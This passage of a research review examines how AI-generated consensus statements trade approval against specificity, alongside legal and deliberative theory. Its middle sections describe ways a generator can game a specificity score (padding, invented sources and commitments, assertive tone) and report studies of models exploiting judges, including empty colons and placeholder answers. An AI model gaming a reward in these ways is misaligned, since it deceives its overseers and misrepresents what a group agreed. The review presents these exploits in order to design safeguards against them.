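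| Gudiño-Rosero | Comparison with the average of other consensus statements | Training reward | Resistance to manipulation |
| Fu and colleagues | The share of perspectives that are distinct | Training reward | Models' scores for coverage and uniqueness, with and without the term |

None of these projects appears to have asked people to vote on statements that the same system wrote with and without a specificity term. Fish and colleagues collected human ratings, but their system had no separate specificity term to remove. Boehmer and colleagues could have switched theirs off by changing one number, but they had no participants to rate the results. A full PROSE run took between 31 and 65 minutes, so producing one slate with c = 0 and another with c = 1 would be quick. Most of the effort would go into recruiting people to write opinions and later rate both slates without knowing which was which.

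## How can a specificity term be gamed?

A specificity term scores a proxy for commitment, such as detail or unusual wording. A generator can therefore raise its score without adding anything the group believes.

Among the earlier drafts on smoking at home, "Children deserve a healthy home" had approval of 0.90 and specificity of 0.20, and "Nobody should smoke in a room with a child" had 0.80 and 0.50. At λ = 0.4, the second draft wins by 1.00 to 0.98. Now suppose the generator adds a date and the name of a report to the first draft, which is a platitude. The members hardly care, so approval slips to 0.89, but the estimator's specificity score rises to 0.60. The first draft now totals 1.13 and wins, and a higher λ would increase its lead.

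The table below shows six rewrites of the same platitude. The last column contains predictions based on how each estimator works, since nobody appears to have run this test.

| Trick | Rewritten platitude | What it would probably fool |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | On this important question, we believe that all children, whoever and wherever they are, deserve a home that is healthy to live in | A predictor that tracks sentence length |
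| Decorative numbers and names | As the 2019 Marlow Report on 4,200 families found, children deserve a healthy home | A predictor or rubric that counts details |
| Invented commitment | Children deserve a healthy home, so landlords should ban smoking in their flats from 2028 | A count of details, and also a count of the actions a statement rules out |
| List of every view | Children deserve a healthy home, though some of us fear for the health services, some for democracy, and one of us doubts that anyone could police a ban | A listener that guesses which group wrote the statement |
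| Decisive tone | Every child must have a healthy home, always and without exception | A language model asked how clear the statement is |
| Precise side issue | Children deserve a healthy home, and people should empty the ashtrays in shared hallways by nine every evening | An average of word concreteness, or a count of details |

Best-of-n selection can select a draft that uses one of these tricks by chance. If each draft has a 5 per cent chance of containing a trick that fools the estimator, a set of 16 has a 56 per cent chance of containing at least one. Training is more dangerous because it makes whatever earned a high score more common in later drafts.

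The evidence on how often this happens comes from other tasks, involving web pages, research ideas and answers to maths problems, among others. It shows that generators and judges can fail in these ways, but not how often a consensus generator would.

### Padding, and what happens when length is penalised

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem came with a correct answer and a wrong one of similar length (171 and 184 words on average), plus a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model that ignored length would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was the shorter or the wordier version.

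An older model did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but it usually picked the correct answer when that answer was padded. Padding the correct answer made several newer models more likely to prefer the wrong one. Their developers had chosen the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. In a consensus system, the older model's bias would favour a padded platitude, while the newer models' bias would favour a short platitude over a rule that spells out its exceptions.

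The obvious guard is to control for length. A designer can give every draft the same word limit, or subtract from the specificity score whatever length alone would predict. (A minimum length, such as the one in PROSE, would encourage padding.)

But a length penalty can push a generator to sound more confident without being more accurate. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a reward model's score minus a penalty for each token. As they raised the penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The average confidence the model expressed in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Confidence and accuracy did not change under the same training without the penalty, so the penalty was the cause. Lamparth and colleagues point out that penalising length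 discourages hedging, and that reward models treat the absence of hedging as confidence. A consensus generator might likewise shorten a statement by cutting the qualification "except where nobody else is at home" while keeping the word "always".

A correction also has to work among the drafts for a single group. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method for removing the effect of length, using five reward models and best-of-n selection. On one set of prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses pooled together. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of them the link with length was stronger than before. Best-of-n selection compares responses to the same prompt, so the pooled figure alone would have wrongly suggested that the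 correction worked.

### Details that nobody mentioned

Some search engines now answer questions with a language model that cites web pages, which gives site owners a reason to rewrite their pages to get cited more. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, simulated five rounds of this contest. In one run, the search engine's only defence was to label suspicious pages, move them down the list and warn its model about them. By the fifth round, a page about two video games contained four to six claims that the original page didn't support, including "over 100 unique dinosaurs".

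Xu and colleagues then added a reward for useful detail. A rewritten page earns

λ · min(c_max, c · n),

where n is the number of facts that the original page supports and the rewrite makes easier to find, c is the credit for each, and c_max is a cap. A page about earphones earns credit for bringing forward their battery life, sweat resistance and weight. It earns nothing for adding "expert-recommended" or "industry-leading". With this reward in place, the page about video games ended up with one unsupported claim.

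The researchers also re-scored the same rewrites under five definitions of what deserves credit. Most additions that looked like facts had support in the original page, but most that cited a source or claimed authority did not. Crediting the second kind would have rewarded people for inventing sources. The Marlow Report in the rewritten platitude is one such addition.

Xu and colleagues found that the reward needed to be paired with a penalty. Their main measure sums the manipulated visibility that the search engine removes and any change in the pages' normal exposure. On shopping queries, the reward and penalty together scored 16.6 points and the penalty alone scored 0.7. The reward alone scored below zero because the rewriters earned it and kept manipulating. When the researchers told the rewriters the rule and let them optimise against it, the combined system scored lower, but still far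 above the penalty alone. This result matters for consensus statements because a generator trained on a reward learns much of the rule.

To borrow this guard, a designer would replace the original page with the participants' opinions. A draft would get credit only for details that can be traced to something a member wrote. The report, the landlords and the hallway ashtrays would then earn nothing. The guard has several limits:

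- A generator can split one detail into several. "Nobody should smoke in a room with a child" contains one rule, while "nobody should smoke in a kitchen, bedroom or bathroom with a child" contains three and forbids less. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and say that the cap reduces it without eliminating it.
- One member's idea is traceable even if everyone else dislikes it, as with double pay for lifeguards. The designer can ask for support from several opinions, but then has to decide how many.
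- Good mediators propose things that nobody has thought of. If the wage-earners are stuck between £11 and £15, someone might suggest £12 now and £14 in two years, and a strict tracing rule would give that timetable no credit.

The system should also trace details to the words people typed, not to a summary the generator wrote. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, the rewriter created an extra web page to support its invented claims, and a checker that relied on this page accepted a substantial share of them.

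### Judges that reward tone, or nothing at all

A language model that grades specificity has its own biases. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a benchmark covering 12 such biases. They took pairs of answers that people had compared, inserted an irrelevant feature, and used a strong model to remove any pair in which the better answer had changed. One of the 12 is concreteness bias, a preference for numbers and technical terms. Their example is a wrong answer containing the claim that 0.110 is "0.20 greater than 0.90". In their example of assertiveness bias, the wrong answer begins with "Undoubtedly".

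*BiasReducer* (2026) uses the same benchmark to test corrected reward models, so it also treats a preference for concreteness as a fault. A model corrected this way might stop rewarding decorative numbers, but it might also reward real ones less.

A decisive tone can sway reward models. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average. Appeals to authority can also sway judges. *BiasScope* (2026) lists "studies show" and "experts believe" among the phrases that judges rely on too heavily, and *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites research in which such appeals raised scores even when the prompt was designed to counter them. In DELTA's adversarial test, direct judges mistook regulatory vocabulary for clarity.

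Some LLM judges have accepted answers with no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, the correct answer and a response, and asked whether the response was correct. One response was a single colon, and another was just the words "Thought process:". The table shows how often five judges marked such responses correct on a test of general knowledge.

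| Judge | Colon | "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 77.2% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 49.2% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.0% | 0.5% |

All of these models are more than a year old, and the last two made few such mistakes on this test. On a different set of questions, though, o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8 per cent of the time. Zhao and colleagues discovered the fault when a training run collapsed and the model began to answer every question in fewer than 30 tokens, often with just an opening phrase such as "Solution".

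To fix this, they cut 20,000 model-written answers down to their first sentence, labelled them all as wrong, and added them to the 160,000 examples used to train a judge. Judges trained this way accepted the empty responses at most 0.2 per cent of the time on the test in the table. The designer of a consensus system could do the same with a few thousand platitudes, padded and decorated in the ways shown above. This should help against tricks that resemble the examples, but a generator may learn others during training.

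*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) describes an unexpected exploit. A 14-billion-parameter model was trained to propose research ideas. The judge compared each idea with the abstract of a real paper on the same question and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The average reward stayed near zero for about six epochs (passes through the training data), then rose sharply and settled near 1.0 by the eleventh. The model had learned to write a placeholder, "... your answer here ...", instead of an idea. The judge could see the real abstract, so it filled in the missing idea while reasoning, compared that idea with the abstract, and found an excellent match.

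A judge of consensus statements could make a subtler version of this mistake. After reading four opinions about children and smoke, it may take "we must protect the vulnerable" to mean a ban near children, and grade the draft as though it said so. The designer can prevent this by asking one judge what the draft rules out before showing it any opinions, and asking another whether the opinions support that reading. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that removing the question from the judge's prompt made it much harder to fool. However, a judge without context may misread a draft that the group would find clear.

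### Combining estimators that fail differently

Tracing and length control have a harder time catching lists of views and precise side issues. Everything in a list can be something people wrote, and one member may really have mentioned the ashtrays. Salimi and colleagues also name "overly specific yet irrelevant" ideas among the ways their generator exploited earlier judges.

These tricks fail on other measures. The list rules nothing out, so it scores zero on a count of forbidden cases. The rule about ashtrays also scores zero if every case concerns smoking near other people. An invented commitment scores well on that count but fails the tracing test. A designer can therefore score each draft in two or three different ways and use the lowest score, so that gaming one measure isn't enough.

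Strict combinations also reject good drafts. If each of three estimators passes 80 per cent of good drafts, and their mistakes are independent, only about half pass all three. Salimi and colleagues accepted a similar loss. They tried over 50 prompts and several designs for their judge on 177 examples labelled by seven experts. In the table, precision is the share of ideas accepted by the judge that the experts also accepted, and recall is the share of ideas accepted by the experts that the judge also accepted.

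| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of embeddings | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Overlap of key terms | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| One query to a language model | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Two analysts who debate, and an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 |

For training, the researchers preferred the judge that rejected 70 per cent of good ideas to one that sometimes rewarded bad ones. The judge they chose accepted no bad ideas in the test, but this perfect precision is based on few acceptances. The published figures imply that the set contained about 55 good ideas, of which the final judge accepted about 17. A judge whose acceptances were wrong one time in ten would still get 17 in a row right about one time in six. The researchers had also refined their prompts on these same examples, which may have inflated the precision.

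The analysts and the evaluator were also copies of one model with different instructions. Three scores from one model are likely to share the same errors, so a consensus system would do better with different kinds of estimators, such as a word list, a set of cases and a likelihood ratio.

### Keeping one measure out of training

If designers use every measure to choose or train the generator, they have none left to check whether the improvement is real. They can hold one out, such as people's judgments about concrete cases, and compare it with the training score from time to time. If the training score rises while the held-out measure stays flat, the generator has probably learned to game the training score.

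This check has to use the trained generator's own drafts, because training can make misleading text more common, and an estimator that works on ordinary text can then fail. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found a similar failure in models that judge answers about pictures. The judges tended to pick the more informative answer, which was the wrong choice in 32 per cent of the original pairs, and their accuracy was above 65 per cent. When the researchers rebalanced the test so that the more informative answer was wrong in half of the pairs, accuracy fell to slightly better than guessing.

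Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that scores on a fixed set of texts can't show whether a correction worked or moved the fault elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every text. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none that reported enough to show which had happened. They recommend measuring what the optimised model writes and tracking features nobody was trying to change, including at least length, confidence and agreement with the user.

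A held-out measure only detects the faults it covers. It also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a designer who trains ten generators and keeps the one with the best held-out score has begun to select on that measure too. Reading some of the highest-scoring drafts as well takes little time, and Salimi and colleagues found their placeholders this way.

### Asking the group what the statement means

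The last safeguard is a vote by the people whose views the statement is meant to express. If they voted only on whether they agree, most of these tricks would still work, since nobody in the smoking group objects to a healthy home for children. Members therefore also need to say on the ballot what the statement implies in a few concrete cases.

Suppose all four members give "Every child must have a healthy home, always and without exception" a 6 out of 7. They then vote on whether the statement forbids a parent to smoke in the kitchen while a child sleeps upstairs. If two say yes and two say no, they agree on the wording but not on what it forbids, and the system can send the draft back with that case attached. If a draft added landlords whom no member had mentioned, asking where they came from would similarly expose the invented commitment. Someone other than the generator should write the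 cases, because the generator could learn to write easy ones.

Fake references and rich formatting swayed human judges as well as language models in research cited by *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), so the Marlow Report might impress the voters too. The ballot should mark any name or figure that can't be traced to a member's opinion. Voters also see only the few drafts that survive selection, and they can reject a bad set but not produce a better one. If the designer later trains a reward model on voters' answers about meaning, its predictions become another proxy the generator can exploit.

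## When is general wording worth keeping?

A specificity term penalizes general wording, but groups sometimes choose such wording deliberately. People who disagree about which speech to protect can still adopt a constitution that protects freedom of speech. Whether a consensus generator should write this way depends on what the group wants the text for and who will settle the cases it leaves open.

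### Principles without applications, outcomes without reasons

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) described how people in legal disputes agree on a result without agreeing on the fundamental principle behind it. They explain only as much as the case needs, and when they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Sunstein considered this a source of social stability and a way for people with different beliefs to show one another respect.

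*Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) considers both agreements on particulars, which help people live under a constitution, and abstract agreements, which help them write one. In an abstract agreement, people accept a formula such as equality under the law despite sharp disagreement on larger questions.

General wording helps only when people agree on a principle but not on how to apply it. When they agree on an outcome for different reasons, the statement needs definite wording. In the smoking group, one member is worried about the health services, and another would accept a ban in homes only around children. A generator that looked for a principle they share would probably produce something general about balance, but both could accept "nobody should smoke in a room with a child" for their own reasons.

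Sunstein's 1995 argument mostly supports a specificity term, though it might seem to defend vague statements. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, his Tanner Lectures, ends by suggesting that agreements on particular outcomes also play a large part outside the law, including in democratic discussion.

The argument does limit what the term should reward. Adding "because smoking burdens the health services" to the rule about children makes it more detailed, but may lose the support of a member who cares only about the child. The term would reward the added reason if it counted details, but not if it counted forbidden actions. Bakker and colleagues told their raters that a good statement should justify its position, and Ravi and colleagues used a rubric that gives points for reasons. Both criteria could work against a group that agrees on what to do but disagrees about why.

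### What open wording is good for

General wording can cover cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose the group had met in 2000 and agreed that nobody should smoke tobacco in a room with a child. E-cigarettes, which became popular years later, would fall outside the rule. "Nobody should expose a child to harmful fumes" would cover them if the vapour turned out to be harmful.

Contracts also leave cases open, since no contract can provide for every strike, flood or change in the law. A court that refused to enforce contracts with gaps would enforce hardly any, so courts fill the gaps with default rules. A group that issues a consensus statement usually has no court to do this, so it can leave cases open more safely if the statement specifies who will decide them or when the group will meet again to do so.

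Open wording can also postpone a dispute that would otherwise prevent any agreement. After the June 1967 war, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242, whose English text calls for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". It does not specify "all" or "some" territories, and a draft with either word would probably have failed. The resolution gave later negotiators a common starting point.

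A text must be general to cover new cases, but it can still be clear. "Nobody may bring an animal into the kitchen" applies to pets that nobody has thought of, and readers will rarely disagree about what it means. A text that postpones a dispute must be ambiguous, because each side has to be able to read it differently. A designer could therefore penalise ambiguity and leave generality alone, for instance by using DELTA without a genericness penalty. The case for ambiguity also depends on it winning support, and Dong and colleagues found no consistent sign that it does in four Polis discussions.

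### Who decides what the text left open

Resolution 242 also shows that general wording can postpone a disagreement without settling it. Israel has read the text as allowing it to keep some of the land, and Arab governments have read it as requiring a withdrawal from all of it. The argument the drafters avoided in 1967 resumed as soon as anyone tried to apply the text, and it has continued since. The ambiguity may not have been a mistake, since without it there may have been no resolution at all. But a system that counted the unanimous vote as consensus on withdrawal would have misreported what the members agreed on.

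When a text leaves a question open, the people who apply it also gain power. US courts limit this power through the constitutional void-for-vagueness doctrine. They strike down a law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it leaves police, prosecutors and juries to decide that for themselves. In *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a pavement and behave in a way that was "annoying" to passers-by. One reason was that what annoys one person doesn't annoy another.

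A similar problem could arise if a housing association adopted "Children deserve a healthy home" as a tenancy condition. One housing officer might evict a parent for smoking on the balcony, while another might do nothing about a parent who smokes beside a cot. Both could cite a statement every tenant had endorsed, though the tenants never chose either interpretation.

The comparison with the vagueness doctrine has limits, because most consensus statements carry no penalty. Even for laws, the precision required varies. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that it tolerates more vagueness in economic regulation than in other laws, and more in laws with civil penalties than in those with criminal ones. It demands more precision where a law threatens a constitutional right such as free speech. A designer could similarly use λ to give precision more weight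 when a statement has more serious consequences.

### When the report of agreement misleads

Readers of a consensus statement may take it as evidence that the group has settled something. Connor (2026) argues in *Computing consensus* that Polis and its experiments with language models produce "illusions of consensus". Polis limits comments to 140 characters and doesn't let participants reply to them. The comments it reports as consensus are the ones that won the most agreement in each opinion group.

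One of the people Connor consulted, Rogier de la Rive Box, leads a civic association in a small city near Amsterdam. His association tried Polis once and gave it up. He told her that the tool had identified consensus although there were "no substantive connections between the statements".

Rewarding specific wording would not ensure that a statement covers trade-offs. A Polis report could say that a town wants a roundabout, a later bus and a cheaper swimming pool, and every item would be specific. Readers still wouldn't know what the town would give up to pay for them, because nobody discussed the items together.

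Connor's other complaint does concern wording. The Computational Democracy Project, which runs Polis, has tested whether the language model Claude could turn summaries of participants' comments into new comments likely to win consensus. Connor expects such systems to produce generic statements that are widely acceptable but only appear to show agreement. Rewarding specific wording could partly address this.

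Connor's evidence is stronger on what the developers mean by consensus than on how often the illusion occurs. She worked mainly from public talks, interviews, papers and media coverage, and she found no other public criticism like de la Rive Box's. She also has a demanding idea of consensus, as something people achieve by talking to each other, while the developers think of it as existing agreement that political conflict hides. If she is right about this, no statement selected from private votes is a consensus, however specific it is.

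### Whether agreement should be the goal

Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, draws on Habermas's theory to make a related objection to the Habermas Machine. Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation, but thinks a machine for generating consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement, moral inclusivity and the kind of rationality it assumes. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, takes the objection to be that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in working out their views together.

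Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, also from 2025, sets out the argument in more detail. For Habermas, people who deliberate must be open to reaching agreement, since otherwise each is only trying to impose a position. That doesn't mean they should end in agreement, and Habermas has called consensus "unattainable". The Habermas Machine, by contrast, cannot conclude that the participants' positions are irreconcilable. Palomo Hernández also objects that the participants never argue with one another, and that the system treats its last statement as final when political decisions should remain open to challenge.

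The first of these objections has a partial remedy. Participants can already give the winning statement a low rating, but the system still returns a winner. A designer could set a minimum approval rating and let the system report when no draft reaches it. This would also reduce the pressure to produce a platitude when a group has nothing else in common.

The remaining objections apply to the whole objective, J, and adding a specificity term doesn't address them. Doing so could even make the problems worse, because a definite statement looks more like a decision than a vague one. A critic who thinks the group should still be arguing would not want the machine to write a more precise conclusion.

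### Stating the disagreement

Tessler and colleagues, in their 2026 account of the Habermas Machine, offer a looser idea of what such a system is for. They take the term "common ground" from linguistics, where it means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. They describe several forms this could take:

- A statement of shared values, in the form "We believe ABC".
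- An account of where the group stands, in the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which can serve as an agenda for the next discussion.
- A "meta-consensus", in which people accept an outcome because the process was fair, even though they don't fully agree with its content.

Each form of consensus implies a different objective. With a meta-consensus, people's predicted agreement with a text understates how far they would accept it, so the system can accept a larger drop in approval to get a definite rule. That only works if the group regards the process as fair, which the reward model isn't trained to predict.

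An account of agreement and disagreement is a different kind of output, and it can be specific about the hardest question without losing members on either side. On smoking, it might read, "We agree that people should not smoke near children. We disagree about whether the government should enforce this in the home." Members who favour enforcement and members who oppose it can both endorse the second sentence, because it describes their dispute correctly.

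The second sentence earns no credit under a count of forbidden actions. That is right for a draft rule, where listing everyone's views is one way to pad a platitude, but wrong for an agenda, where the group asked for that list. For an agenda, the designer could instead test whether the reported disagreement is real. If the reward model predicts that two members would strongly support enforcement and two would strongly oppose it, the sentence is probably accurate. The first sentence still needs a specificity term, because otherwise the generator could write that the group agrees that children matter and disagrees about the rest. Nobody appears to have tested such an objective. Zaghouani has proposed a similar output, a "tension" line in every draft that names the group's unresolved value conflicts, but has not tested it either.

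A large group may need several statements. Tessler and colleagues warn that optimising for endorsement among thousands of people might produce short, bland texts, even though the Habermas Machine's statements for small groups were informative. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten and then finding common ground at each table, within each cluster of ten tables, and finally across all ten clusters.

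Drafting statements at separate tables and then combining them in stages doesn't by itself make the final text more specific. Suppose each table adopts the highest minimum wage that all its members accept, and each later stage does the same with the statements it receives. Whoever will accept the least then determines the final figure, just as if all 1,000 people had decided together. But the system can also publish the table statements. If 90 tables accepted at least £13 and the final figure is £11, readers can see how much agreement was lost in the last stages.

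### A charter and a by-law

Suppose a council asks the smoking group for the opening line of a children's charter, which schools, housing officers and park wardens will consult for decades, and for a draft by-law on smoking at home. The table shows invented scores for the three drafts from the earlier discussion of weights and for a new draft, listed second.

| Draft | Approval | Actions it rules out | Value conflicts it settles |
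|---|---|---|---|
| Children deserve a healthy home | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A child's health comes before an adult's freedom to smoke | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Nobody should smoke in a room with a child | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Smoking in a home where a child lives should carry a £200 fine | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

If specificity is measured by the actions a draft rules out, the new draft doesn't change the earlier result. A low λ still selects the platitude, a high λ selects the fine, and a narrow range in between selects the rule about rooms. That rule would be an odd opening for a charter, and it lacks the penalty the by-law needs. So no single λ gives the charter a principle and the by-law a penalty.

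Lowering λ for the charter selects the platitude, so it doesn't solve the problem. The second draft is also general, but a housing officer can learn from it which consideration comes first when two conflict. It scores higher than the platitude only when λ is above 1, and at those values the fine scores higher than both.

The charter therefore needs a different measure of specificity as well as a different weight. If specificity means the share of likely value conflicts that a draft settles, the second draft wins at any λ above about 0.07. A λ of 0.5 would then suit both texts, but only by coincidence, because it multiplies a different quantity in each.

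For the by-law, a high λ selects a fine that one member almost entirely rejects. The council may reasonably decide to put a rule with so little support from one side to a vote, or send it back to the group, before anyone enforces it.

Someone also has to decide what each text is for. Zaghouani proposes that facilitators and participants' representatives agree, before a deliberation begins, on acceptable ranges for the weights and on when they may change. For example, the system might give more weight to diversity in early rounds and to endorsement in the last ones. The proposed objective has no specificity term. If a designer added one and followed that schedule, specificity could lose influence just as the group was settling the final wording. For a by-law, which others have to apply, specificity might instead need more weight in the last rounds.

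Deciding the statement's purpose in advance also protects the group from whoever runs the system. Otherwise, an official who dislikes the by-law could wait for the drafts, choose "Children deserve a healthy home", and say the council had only wanted a statement of values.
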